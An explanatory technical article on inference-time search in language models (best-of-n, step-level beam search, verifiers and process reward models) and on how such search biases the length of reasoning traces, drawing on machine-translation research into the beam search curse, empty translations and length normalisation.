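# How search at inference time changes the length and reliability of language model reasoning

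## How a model's output is searched and scored

Inference-time search is a family of methods for getting better answers from a language model after training. A program has the model produce several candidate outputs, scores each one, and keeps those with the highest scores. Engineers used such methods in machine translation long before language models could solve mathematics problems, and now apply them to the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

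The search uses scores to choose which reasoning to return. If short solutions tend to score higher than long ones, the search will return a larger share of short solutions than the model writes. The size of this shift depends on what computes the score and how extensively the program searches.

### Tokens, probabilities and reasoning traces

The language model that produces the candidates, here called the generator, works one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and the text so far. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the generator again. This repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end of the output or the text reaches a length limit.

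The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. For a prompt x and an output of T tokens:

P(output | x) = P(token 1 | x) × P(token 2 | x, token 1) × … × P(token T | x, tokens 1 to T−1)

Each token's probability is at most one, so adding a token can never raise the product of the probabilities. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each give a product of about 0.35, and twenty give about 0.12. Programs usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

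A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach its models to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. The models also learn to use it to try different strategies and recognise mistakes. A trace consists of ordinary tokens, so a program can sample it, score it and cut it off like any other text.

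### The procedures

Six procedures cover most of the ground.

- Greedy decoding: at each position, take the most probable token.
- Single sampling: at each position, draw a token at random in proportion to its probability. Two runs will usually differ.
- Repeated sampling with majority voting: sample n complete outputs independently, read off the final answer of each, and return the most common answer.
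- Best-of-n: sample n complete outputs independently, score each one, and return the output with the highest score.
- Beam search over tokens: hold a fixed number of partial outputs, the beam width. Extend each by every possible next token, rank all the extensions by total log-probability, keep the best up to the beam width, and repeat.
- Beam search over reasoning steps: do the same with whole steps, such as lines of a solution, and usually with a separate model supplying the score.

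Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, give a step-level version for competition mathematics:

1. Sample N candidates for the first step.
2. Score each candidate.
3. Keep the N/M candidates with the highest scores.
4. Sample M continuations from each survivor, which makes N candidates again, and return to step 2.

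The loop ends when the solutions are complete or after 40 rounds. Snell and colleagues call M, the number of continuations per survivor, the "beam width". In token-level beam search, the term means the number of survivors, which is 64 in their setting of N = 256 and M = 4.

### One problem, searched twice

One of their examples is a unit puzzle that asks how many daps equal 42 baps, if four daps equal seven yaps and five yaps equal three baps. The answer is 40. Suppose the generator would write the four solutions below, and a verifier gives them these invented scores.

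| Solution | Opening step | Score of opening | Final answer | Score when complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 baps are 70 yaps | 0.70 | 40 | 0.85 |
| B | 42 baps are 25.2 yaps | 0.45 | 14.4 | 0.20 |
| C | One dap is 7/4 yaps | 0.40 | 40 | 0.90 |
| D | One bap is 5/3 yaps | 0.65 | 122.5 | 0.30 |

Best-of-4 generates all four solutions in full, returns C and discards the rest. Majority voting would also return 40, because two solutions give that answer and the other two each give a different one.

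Step-level beam search with N = 4 and a beam width of 2 scores the openings first. It keeps A and D and drops B and C after a single line. It then scores two continuations of each. A continues with "70 yaps are 40 daps" (0.90) or "70 yaps are 122.5 daps" (0.25), and D continues with "42 baps are 70 yaps" (0.70) or "one yap is 4/7 of a dap" (0.60). The search keeps the continuations that scored 0.90 and 0.70 and ends with the answer 40.

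Beam search avoided generating the rest of B, whose first line was already wrong. It also discarded C, the solution that best-of-4 returned, because its correct opening happened to score low. This did no harm here, since A led to the same answer. But with a beam width of 1 and a verifier that ranked B's opening first, every later candidate would have contained the wrong conversion, and later scoring could not have recovered the right one. Best-of-n can make a selection error only at the end, when the solutions being scored are complete.

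### What supplies the score

The generator's probability takes the least extra computation to use as a score, because the program has already computed it. It measures how typical a text is of the generator's output. A wrong calculation in familiar phrasing can easily score higher than a right one in odd phrasing, and short outputs have the arithmetical advantage described above. Length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the output's length or a function of it, offsets that advantage, though not always by the right amount.

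A verifier is a model trained or prompted to judge solutions. An outcome verifier gives one score to a finished solution. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of inference as search, groups this score with other signals that arrive only at the end, such as the result of running a program. A value model scores an unfinished trace by estimating the chance that the generator will reach a correct answer from there. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a trace.

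The last two overlap more than you would expect from their names. Snell and colleagues trained their process reward model (PRM) by having the generator continue from each step 16 times and labeling the step with the share of continuations that ended correctly, so its scores estimate the chance of eventual success. Such a PRM can give a high score to a true but useless step, because the step doesn't lower that chance. It can also give a high score to a wrong step if the generator often recovers from it.

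To score a whole solution, Snell and colleagues used the score of its last step, which worked best in their tests. Earlier researchers had multiplied the step scores or taken the lowest. Those methods can penalize longer solutions, because a product of numbers below one shrinks with each added step, and a minimum can fall but never rise. Snell and colleagues also replaced plain best-of-n with a weighted form that combines it with majority voting. It adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

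Verifiers can be biased toward longer or shorter answers, and they differ in calibration, which is how closely their scores match the actual frequency of correct answers. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports that a verifier that scores all the candidates together is better calibrated than one that scores each separately, and that best-of-64 accuracy on hard mathematics improved by up to 6% over the baselines.

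### Coverage, search error and model error

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one generated output is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability p, then n independent samples include a correct one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A 63% chance of at least one correct sample takes about 100 samples when p = 0.01 and about 10,000 when p = 0.0001. Parallel methods therefore plateau under practical budgets once they have solved the easier problems, as *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes.

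A correct candidate is worth nothing until the program picks it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write final accuracy as a product:

P(correct submission) = coverage × P(correct submission | a correct candidate exists)

Yang and colleagues had five low-cost reasoning models generate three candidates per problem and then choose among their own candidates. Qwen3-Next-80B produced a correct candidate for 38 of 60 mathematics problems but submitted only 30 correct answers, because it chose a wrong candidate for the other eight. GLM-5 produced a correct program for 88 of 100 programming problems and submitted 55. In 27 of the 33 losses, the selection stage returned no valid choice, which is more a fault of the procedure than of the model's judgement. Selection is much easier when candidates can be run. When the researchers instead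 picked the program that passed the most public test examples, the five models together submitted a correct program in 453 of the 457 cases where they had produced one.

A search can return a wrong result because it fails to find the output that the scorer ranks highest (search error) or because the scorer ranks a worse output above a better one (model error).

Suppose a generator gives the opening word "Since" a probability of 0.6 and "Let" 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after "Since" and 0.9 after "Let". Greedy decoding takes "Since" and ends with an output of probability 0.30. Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both openings and finds the output of probability 0.36, so greedy decoding made a search error. If the 0.30 output is correct and the 0.36 output is wrong, the scorer also has a model error, since it gives the wrong output a higher probability. Greedy decoding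 avoids the wrong output only by luck, and beam search returns it. Machine translation researchers saw this problem on a large scale when wider beams gave them shorter and worse translations.

Over-optimisation occurs when more search against an imperfect scorer raises the score but lowers true quality. Each added candidate is another chance for an output to score high for reasons other than quality. A scorer that works well with 4 candidates may therefore fail with 4,000, and a test with 4 would not reveal the problem.

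### Lengthening one trace and searching over many

A model can use more computation without producing more candidates. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) sorts test-time scaling methods into parallel scaling, which draws several independent responses; sequential scaling, which refines a response in stages; and internal scaling, in which the model adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the task.

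A model that reasons for longer may try several approaches in one trace and abandon most of them, but the abandoned attempts remain in the trace. When a search chooses among many traces, the rejected candidates are lost unless someone logs them, and the selected trace looks like ordinary output from the generator. Search can also change the typical length of the output without changing the generator, whereas a longer single trace reflects how the generator tends to write.

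Revision and selection can be combined. Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise its answers in sequence and found that it turned about 38% of correct answers into incorrect ones. They therefore used majority voting or a verifier to choose an answer from the whole chain of revisions.

### Where the methods are in use

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, lists greedy decoding, beam search and sampling among the standard ways to generate text. But outside developers cannot run token-level beam search on the newest reasoning models, because it needs token log-probabilities, and OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove requests for these whenever the model reasons. They can still sample whole outputs and choose among them, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* calls parallel repeated sampling the most common form of test-time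 scaling.

OpenAI sells both longer reasoning and parallel computation. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting for parallel computation. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced a "max" setting that gives one model more time to reason and an "ultra" setting that coordinates four agents in parallel by default. Ultra divides a task among the agents, so it is not simply best-of-4.

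Tree search over reasoning steps, which includes step-level beam search, suits a narrower range of tasks. Wei and colleagues find it most effective where a program can reliably check the result, as in mathematics and code. They say that Monte Carlo tree search, a popular variant, routinely gains 10–40% over greedy decoding on such tasks. Developers also use tree search to produce traces for training. If the scorer favors traces of a certain length, a model trained on them could produce similar lengths even when it later runs without search.

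### Truncated and padded deliberation

Deliberation is truncated when a reasoning trace ends before completing the work the problem needs, and padded when steps that add no information make the trace longer. Token count alone can't identify either one, because an easy problem may need only four lines.

The baseline for selected traces has to be unfiltered traces from the same generator on the same problem, with the same prompt and settings. The comparison should run problem by problem, because hard problems draw longer traces and an average across problems would mix the effect of difficulty with the effect of selection. Traces that hit a token limit should be counted separately, because the limit rather than the scorer cut them short.

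If score and length are jointly normal across samples, with correlation ρ, and length has standard deviation σ, best-of-n selection shifts the mean length by roughly ρ × σ × e(n), where e(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws (about 1.03 for n = 4 and 2.34 for n = 64). Even a weak correlation can therefore change length noticeably when n is large. With σ = 200 tokens and ρ = −0.3, the selected trace is on average about 60 tokens shorter than an unselected one at n = 4 and about 140 tokens shorter at n = 64.

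A change in length alone is not evidence that the search did harm. To test for truncation, an experimenter could remove the final answer from a selected trace and have the generator continue reasoning several times. If the continuations are correct more often than the original answers were, the traces stopped too soon. The experimenter would also need to repeat the test on unselected traces, because extra reasoning may help any trace. Only a larger improvement in the selected traces would be evidence against the search.

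The method Snell and colleagues used for training labels, which samples 16 continuations, can also measure padding. The experimenter estimates the generator's chance of success before and after each step, and a step that leaves it unchanged may be padding. Sixteen continuations are too few to detect small changes, because the standard error of each estimate can be as high as 0.125. With 400 continuations, it is at most 0.025. Even then, the method can't distinguish an empty step from one that re-checks a correct calculation, though the same kind of check would have caught a mistake on another problem. The experimenter can still fairly compare the share of steps that leave the chance of success unchanged in selected and unselected traces.

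## Wider beams and shorter translations

Before neural networks became standard in machine translation, widening the beam reliably improved translations. Phrase-based statistical systems, which assembled translations from a stored table of phrase pairs, typically used beam widths of 100 to 500, according to *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (Yang, Huang and Ma, 2018). Most neural systems used 5 or fewer, and Google's used 3. Engineers chose narrow beams for neural systems because they were faster and because translations got worse past a certain width.

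*Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning* (Sountsov and Sarawagi, 2016) described the effect for long outputs. The usual reference is *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017), which lists the effect alongside problems such as rare words and small training sets.

### Eight language pairs

Koehn and Knowles tested neural systems that Edinburgh had built for the 2016 round of WMT, a yearly comparison of translation systems. They changed only the beam width and measured translation quality on eight language pairs. In almost every pair, quality rose up to some width and then fell. The best width was 4 for Czech–English and about 30 for English–Romanian.

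Koehn and Knowles then repeated the test with length normalisation. This moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases and raised peak quality in five of the eight language pairs, but quality still fell beyond the peak. They named shorter translations as the main cause of the decline. They gave no lengths for this test, but in another, an English–Spanish neural system's translations of very long sentences were 0.859 times as long as the human ones, compared with 1.024 times for a phrase-based system.

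### BLEU and its brevity penalty

These researchers measured quality with BLEU, which compares a translation with one or more human translations, called references. It takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares (p1 to p4) in a geometric mean. It then multiplies the result by a brevity penalty:

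BLEU = penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

penalty = min(1, e^(1 − 1/r)), where r = output length ÷ reference length

Without the penalty, a system could score well by translating only the few words it was likely to get right. An output 90% as long as the reference loses about a tenth of its score, and an output half as long loses 63%. An output longer than the reference receives no penalty, but its extra words tend to lower the four shares. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100.

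A lower BLEU score under a wider beam can therefore mean that the translations are less accurate or only that they are shorter. Anyone who knows the length ratio r can calculate the brevity penalty and divide the score by it to tell which.

### Fewer words, not worse ones

Murray and Chiang (2018) published both numbers for four systems in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*. The table gives their Russian–English results without length correction. The last two columns are calculated from the formula above.

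| Beam width | BLEU | Length ratio | Brevity penalty | BLEU without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 23.8 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 23.3 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 28.2 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 28.4 |
| 1000 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 0.11 | about 34 |

The words that remained matched the reference at least as often as before. Missing words caused nearly all of the loss, and at a width of 1000, 37.3% of the translations were empty. The rise to 34 probably reflects a change in the mix of sentences rather than better translation, because the wide beam damaged short sentences much less than long ones, so short sentences supplied more of the remaining words. On sentences with references of up to 10 words, widening the beam from 10 to 1000 lowered the score by less than 2 points.

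METEOR, which rewards covering the content of the reference, also fell over the same range, from 30.9 to 12.8, so the loss is not an artefact of BLEU's brevity penalty.

Murray and Chiang's English–French system is an exception because its translations were slightly too long at a beam width of 10, with a length ratio of 1.03. Widening the beam to 100 brought the ratio to 1.00 and raised BLEU from 25.8 to 26.1. At a width of 200, the ratio was 0.92 and BLEU fell to 24.3. That BLEU followed length so closely suggests that wide beams do harm mainly by shortening translations.

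Yang, Huang and Ma, who named the "beam search curse", studied how the search arrived at short outputs. They trained a Chinese–English system on two million sentence pairs and found that BLEU fell at beam widths beyond 3. As the beam widened, the search also produced its first, second and third end-of-sentence tokens at steadily earlier positions.

They then plotted the 242 finished candidates that a beam of 80 had found for one source sentence, and the shorter candidates had clearly higher scores. The two effects compound because a wider beam finds more short candidates, and the shortest of these tend to score highest. One sentence is thin evidence that shorter candidates score higher, but this also follows from the way probabilities multiply.

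### How an empty translation wins

Suppose the correct translation of a sentence is ten tokens long, counting the end-of-sentence token, and the generator gives each token a probability of 0.8. It also gives the end-of-sentence token a probability of 0.12 at the first position, which would make the translation empty. The correct translation and the empty one compare as follows.

| | Ten-token translation | Immediate stop |
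|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.107 | 0.12 |
| Total log-probability | −2.23 | −2.12 |
| Log-probability per token | −0.22 | −2.12 |

At every position, the generator gives the right word a much higher probability than any other, yet the empty output is more probable than the whole translation. After nine tokens, the translation's probability is 0.134, still higher than the empty output's, but the tenth token brings it below.

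In this example, greedy decoding never returns the empty output, because it picks the first word, which has probability 0.8, and cannot go back. Beam search returns the empty output if it stays in the beam until the correct translation has grown long enough to be less probable. In many versions of the algorithm, finished and unfinished candidates compete for the same places, so other promising openings can push the empty output out of a narrow beam before then. A wider beam has more places, so the empty output is more likely to stay in it.

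In one of Murray and Chiang's examples, with much smaller probabilities, the model had to translate a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in pairs rowing. The empty translation had a log-probability of −10.1, or about one chance in 24,000, and ranked 622nd among the candidates for the first position. A beam of 150 would have dropped it immediately, but a beam of 1000 kept it. By the third step, the correct translation already scored lower than the empty one.

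Longer sentences are more vulnerable to early stopping because a full translation's probability falls with its length. At 0.8 per token, a translation of 20 tokens has a probability of about 0.012 and one of 30 tokens about 0.001, so a translation that stops early can outscore the longer one with a lower probability. This fits the small loss that Murray and Chiang found on short sentences.

Phrase-based systems also multiplied probabilities and favored short translations. But Yang, Huang and Ma point out that these systems finished only when they had covered every word of the source sentence. A neural system finishes whenever the search picks the end-of-sentence token, even if half the source is untranslated.

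### Label bias

Murray and Chiang attribute the problem to label bias, a weakness of models that generate a sentence one word at a time. After any opening, good or bad, the probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to one. If a model gives a bad opening too much probability, the later words determine how that probability is divided among the sentences that begin with it, but cannot reduce the total.

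They illustrate this with a toy system that translates the French *un hélicoptère* word by word. After processing only *un*, the system gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. The next word, *hélicoptère*, can be translated as "helicopter", "chopper", "whirlybird" or "autogyro". The first three follow "a" and split its 0.6 equally, so each gets 0.2. Only "autogyro" can follow "an", so it keeps the full 0.4, and "an autogyro" becomes the most probable translation. Greedy search would have avoided this mistake by discarding "an" at the first step.

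The end-of-sentence token is the extreme case because nothing can follow it. A translation that stops early loses no further probability, while a full translation shares probability with every other way of wording the sentence. The generator must therefore make stopping at the first position unlikely enough to offset the log-probability that a full translation loses over all its later tokens. Otherwise, stopping scores higher than continuing.

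Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, dispute the diagnosis of label bias. They argue that label bias affects models that must choose a word before they have seen the whole input, as the toy system does, whereas a standard neural translator reads the entire source sentence first. Murray and Chiang acknowledge this difference but argue, in effect, that such a model can still misjudge the opening of a translation. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to call this problem label bias.

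Researchers disagree about whether the model itself causes the short translations. Eikema and Aziz trained models to translate between English and German, Sinhala and Nepali, in both directions, and drew random samples from each. The samples were about as long as the human references, but beam search on the same models usually gave shorter translations. So the models had learned roughly how long translations are, and searching for the single most probable output made the translations shorter.

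The ten-token example shows how both can be true. A program that samples from that generator would return nothing in 12 runs out of 100. The other 88 runs would begin a translation, but they would be spread over many wordings, which could each have a probability below 0.12. Real generators spread their probability widely. For sentences like those in the training data, Eikema and Aziz found that the distinct translations among 1,000 samples covered an average of 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair.

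The evidence that the generator is not at fault is stronger in some cases than in others. A translator that returns nothing 12% of the time is defective, but one that does so once in 24,000 samples is fine for almost any purpose. Even then, beam search with a width of 1000 can still return the empty output.

Murray and Chiang also expected the problem to grow when training data is scarce, because a weaker model more often scores the openings of translations inaccurately. Widening the beam from 10 to 150 lowered their Russian–English system's BLEU score by 2.4 points with all the training data and 3.6 with half of it, but only 1.9 with a tenth.

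### Length normalisation and word rewards

Engineers had two common ways to offset the advantage of short outputs. For an output of m tokens with total log-probability s, the corrected scores are:

- Length normalisation: s / m
- Word reward: s + γ × m, where γ is a fixed bonus per token

In the ten-token example, the full translation scores −0.22 after length normalisation, well above the empty output's −2.12. A word reward also ranks the translation first if γ exceeds about 0.012, because the translation's original score is only 0.11 lower and the reward is added nine more times than for the empty output. Google's system used a softer form of normalisation that divides s by ((5 + m) / 6)^α. Setting α to 0 leaves s unchanged, and larger values favor longer outputs more strongly.

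Murray and Chiang tuned γ automatically on about a thousand sentences, using a procedure that raises the reward when the outputs are shorter than the references and lowers it when they are longer. As expected, the length ratio returned to about one. The table shows translation quality separately, listing the BLEU points that each system lost when the beam widened and how many each correction restored at the wider setting.

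| System | Widths compared | Lost by widening | Restored by length normalisation | Restored by word reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian–English | 10 and 1000 | 21.2 | 21.6 | 22.0 |
| French–English | 10 and 200 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 10.4 |
| German–English | 10 and 75 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| English–French | 10 and 200 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Some corrections raised scores by more than the wide beam had lowered them, because the translations were already too short at a width of 10. Comparing corrected scores with each other is therefore a stricter test. With the word reward, the Russian–English system scored within 0.1 points of 26.5 at every width from 10 to 150, and 25.7 at 1000. With length normalisation, it scored 26.2 at a width of 10 and 25.3 at 1000. Correcting the length therefore reduced a loss of more than 20 points to about one point.

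A word reward needs careful tuning. At a beam width of 10, the best reward γ was 0.353 for the English–French system and 1.20 for the French–English one, although both had the same architecture and training data. At a width of 50, varying γ between 0 and 1.2 changed BLEU by more than 5 points for German–English. Too large a reward can make translations too long. With γ = 0.643, the value for Russian–English at a width of 50, every extra token with a probability above about 0.53 raises the total score, whether or not the translation needs it.

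One remedy is to cap the reward. Yang, Huang and Ma tested a bounded reward, which stops growing once the translation reaches the length that a small network predicts from the source sentence. They also tested BP-Norm, which adds the logarithm of BLEU's brevity penalty to the normalised score, using the predicted length in place of the reference length.

Without a correction, their system scored 32.88 on the test set at a beam width of 5, with a length ratio of 0.87. At widths of about 40, it scored 34.26 with length normalisation, but the length ratio was still only 0.88. The bounded reward scored 36.13 with a ratio of 0.97, and BP-Norm scored 36.22 with a ratio of 0.99. BP-Norm also scored slightly higher at these widths than at widths of about 15, so a wider beam helped again.

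Length normalisation improved the length ratio much less here than in Murray and Chiang's experiments, perhaps partly because of when the search stopped. A common rule ends the search once the top-ranked candidate is finished. This is safe with plain log-probability, because further tokens can only lower a score. But a normalised score can rise as the output grows, so the rule may end the search before it reaches a longer, better candidate. When Yang, Huang and Ma continued the search until no candidate could overtake the best finished one, the result with length normalisation improved from 34.26 to 35.14.

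### Copies of the source sentence

A wide beam can also return a translation of normal length that is entirely wrong. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found such cases when they plotted the BLEU scores of sampled translations against their probabilities. In one cluster of samples with extremely high probability and BLEU scores near zero, an English–French system had copied the English sentence nearly unchanged.

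The generator had learned this copying from its training data. In two standard datasets, English–German and English–French, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the translations were largely copies of the source. The English–French system returned copies for 2.6% of sentences with greedy decoding, 2.9% at a beam width of 5 and 3.5% at a width of 20.

Ott and colleagues tested whether copies caused the damage by replacing a known share of the translations in clean training data with copies of the source sentences. With a beam of 20, a system trained on 1% copies scored 3.3 BLEU points lower than one trained on none. With 10% copies, scores fell by more than half at every beam setting except greedy decoding.

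Token probabilities explain why beam width matters. The first word of a copy is very unlikely, since the generator's training data contains few copies. But after about three copied words, the rest is almost certain to be a copy too. Suppose the first copied word has probability 0.01 and each of the next 19 has 0.99. The copy's probability is then about 0.008. A genuine translation of 20 tokens at 0.7 each has a probability of about 0.0008, a tenth as much. A narrow beam drops the copy at the first word, while a wide one keeps it long enough for its total probability to exceed the translation's.

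Length normalisation doesn't help here because both outputs have 20 tokens. Ott and colleagues ranked their candidates by normalised scores throughout, but BLEU on 500 English–French sentences still fell from 41.6 at a width of 5 to 33.5 at a width of 200. They concluded that noisy training data was at least partly responsible for the drop. Removing suspect sentence pairs from the training data and discarding outputs that shared half their words with the source greatly reduced it, and the two measures worked best together. On a small, clean dataset, wider beams improved the translations.

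Yang, Huang and Ma reject this explanation of the curse because, they argue, only datasets of European languages contain copies. This limits where the copying result applies but doesn't refute it. Their own Chinese–English system got worse because its outputs were short. Ott and colleagues had already normalised for length, and they found a different error, copying, that the same scorer also ranked too high.

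### Unlikely openings

An early stop and a copied sentence both begin with a token to which the generator assigns low probability. The rest of the copied sentence is then nearly certain, while an early stop has no further tokens. Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, found this pattern across three text-generation tasks. As the beam widened, a disproportionate share of the outputs had very improbable tokens near the beginning, followed by more probable ones. These outputs tended to get lower quality scores than outputs that were less probable overall but lacked the pattern.

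Cohen and Beck call a step that departs from the model's first choice a "discrepancy", a term they borrowed from research on search algorithms. A discrepancy is large when the chosen token is much less probable than the most probable one. When they barred beam search from making large discrepancies, widening the beam no longer reduced performance. They argue that the earlier explanations in translation and image captioning are special cases of their account.

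In the ten-token example, the log-probability of stopping immediately is 1.9 below that of the best first word. In the other example, the first copied word is more than 4 below the best alternative, if that alternative has a probability of 0.7. A limit of 1.5 on this gap would exclude both. The search could still start a solution with a word of probability 0.4 when the most likely word has 0.6, because their log-probabilities differ by only 0.4. Exploring such second choices is the reason for using beam search.

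This kind of limit doesn't change the scorer. The empty output still has a higher probability than the translation, but the search never reaches it. A word reward does change the ranking, but only according to length, so it would not lower the copy's rank. This may be why length corrections worked so well on Murray and Chiang's data but left a large loss on Ott and colleagues' data.

### Narrow beams as standard practice

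A narrow beam also misses these outputs, through search errors that happen to be useful. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) therefore suggests that the curse may be a blessing, since small beams give coherent text even though the most probable output is often empty. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) had used exact search to measure how often such errors occur.

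It is less clear how much the problem affects translation with large language models. *Salute the Classic* (2024) revisited Koehn and Knowles's six challenges with Llama 2, an open model from Meta that the researchers had trained further to translate German into English, and concluded that the beam search problem may not apply to such models.

Researchers still choose beam widths with the old result in mind. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) translated into 124 languages with beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7, citing Koehn and Knowles, and Cohen and Beck, as their reason for going no wider. The best width varied greatly between target languages, which suggests that a single default works poorly for some of them. But Murray and Chiang's narrowest beam was 10, so these experiments did not test the widths at which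 the older systems lost most of their words.

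## Exact search and the empty translation

Even a beam of 1000 examines only a tiny part of the possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne nevertheless describe a way to find the output that a translation system ranks first.

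### How the exact search works

Each added token lowers an output's log-probability, so once a search has found a finished translation with a log-probability of −10, it can abandon every partial translation that has fallen below −10.

1. Run ordinary beam search and record the log-probability of its result as the score to beat.
2. Extend one partial translation as far as possible before returning to the alternatives, and try the end-of-sentence token first at every position.
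3. Abandon any partial translation that falls below the score to beat.
4. When a finished translation exceeds that score, record its log-probability as the new score to beat.

When the search has no partial translations left to extend, the best finished translation it has found is certain to be the most probable one. Trying the end-of-sentence token first saves time, because a short output with a high score lets the search abandon many longer ones early. The method is too slow for everyday translation, but it can process a whole test set.

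### Half of the best-scoring translations were empty

Stahlberg and Byrne trained an English–German Transformer, the type of network that most language models use, on data from the 2018 round of WMT. They tested it on 2,169 news sentences from the 2015 round.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
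| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The generator gave its highest probability to an empty translation for more than half of the sentences, and for nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Three other systems had the same fault, at rates of 47.7% for an older recurrent network, 41.2% for a convolutional one and 25.8% for a larger, better Transformer.

The beam of 10 never returned an empty translation, so it must have made a search error on every sentence where the model ranked the empty one first. It made search errors on 57.7% of sentences, and about nine in ten of those errors (51.8 percentage points) were of this kind. These search errors hid a model error, so a researcher who saw only the BLEU score would have concluded that the system translated fairly well and that a better search might improve it further. Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower and still left search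 errors on 53.6% of sentences.

Stahlberg and Byrne then barred translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence. Many outputs were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source, so short translations had a general advantage, of which the empty translation was the extreme case. They also required exact search to match the length of the translation found with a beam of 10. On the 48.3% of sentences they used for this slower test, both searches scored 37.0 BLEU. When they used the length of the human reference instead, exact search scored 37.9. The generator ranked translations of the right length well enough, and its worst mistakes came from ranking translations of different lengths against each other.

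Length normalisation also brought the exact search's translations back to roughly the right length. Their BLEU score was 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 that the narrow beam had reached without normalisation.

### Training that leaves probability on stopping

The training data contains no empty translations, so training should teach a generator not to stop immediately. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) tested two reasons why training might fail to do this.

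The first is label smoothing, a common training method that discourages overconfidence. It trains the model to give the correct token a probability slightly below 1, such as 0.9, and to spread the rest over the vocabulary. In the German–English system, label smoothing lowered the reference translation's average log-probability per token from −0.40 to −0.51. Over a reference of 20 tokens, that difference lowers the total from −8.0 to −10.2. The empty translation scored −8.94 without smoothing and −9.41 with it, so it outscores such a reference only with smoothing.

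But label smoothing accounts for less than a fifth of the German–English system's empty translations. With smoothing, 52.5% of its translations were empty at a beam size of 512, compared with 43.0% without. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, also trained translation systems without label smoothing, and wide beams still sharply lowered translation quality.

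The second reason is that all sentences end with the same token. A network computes a token's probability by comparing its current internal state with a fixed list of numbers that represents the token. Because the end-of-sentence token is correct at many different positions, the network has difficulty making it very unlikely at the first position alone. When Shi and colleagues used a different end token for each translation length, the log-probability of stopping immediately fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and the share of empty German–English translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

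In another experiment, they removed training pairs in which the translation had an unusual length for its source sentence. The share of empty English–German translations fell from 42.5% to 20.0%, and to 1.0% with a stricter filter. These results are good evidence that the training caused the empty translations, because changing it nearly eliminated them. The experiments explain less about short translations in general, since even with separate end tokens, the German–English outputs were only 0.74 times as long as the references.

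Shi and colleagues also trained systems for Japanese and Chinese, which returned empty translations for only 1% to 3% of sentences. They attribute this to translation lengths that are easier to predict. Judging from their figures, sentence length may also matter. If we divide the log-probability of the empty translation by the reference's average log-probability per token, we get the length at which the two score equally, which is 16 to 21 tokens in all four directions. The Japanese–Chinese test set included everyday expressions, which are probably shorter than that.

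### The most probable output and the typical one

Eikema and Aziz object to judging a generator by its most probable output. They drew 1,000 sample translations of each sentence from their own systems. Among sentences held out from the training data, between 7.2% and 29.1% had at least one empty sample, depending on the language pair. For those sentences, an average of 1.2 of the 1,000 samples were empty. When translating between German and English, in either direction, all 1,000 samples were different for more than a third of the sentences, so no translation was more frequent than the others.

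A generator that gives its first choice a probability of 0.8 at each of 20 positions shows why. Its most probable output uses the first choice every time and has a probability of 0.012. An ordinary sample uses a different choice about four times. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of reasoning to explain why a random draw almost never gives the most probable text. Information theorists use the term "typical set" for the region where ordinary samples fall.

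Eikema and Aziz call the quality of their samples reasonable, which fits some of their results better than others. On held-out sentences, single samples averaged a METEOR score of 25.9, compared with 29.4 for beam search. On English–German news, they scored 20.5, compared with 34.9 for beam search. Some samples were good translations, though. When the reference translation was used to choose the best sample, 5 to 25 samples were enough to beat beam search in most cases.

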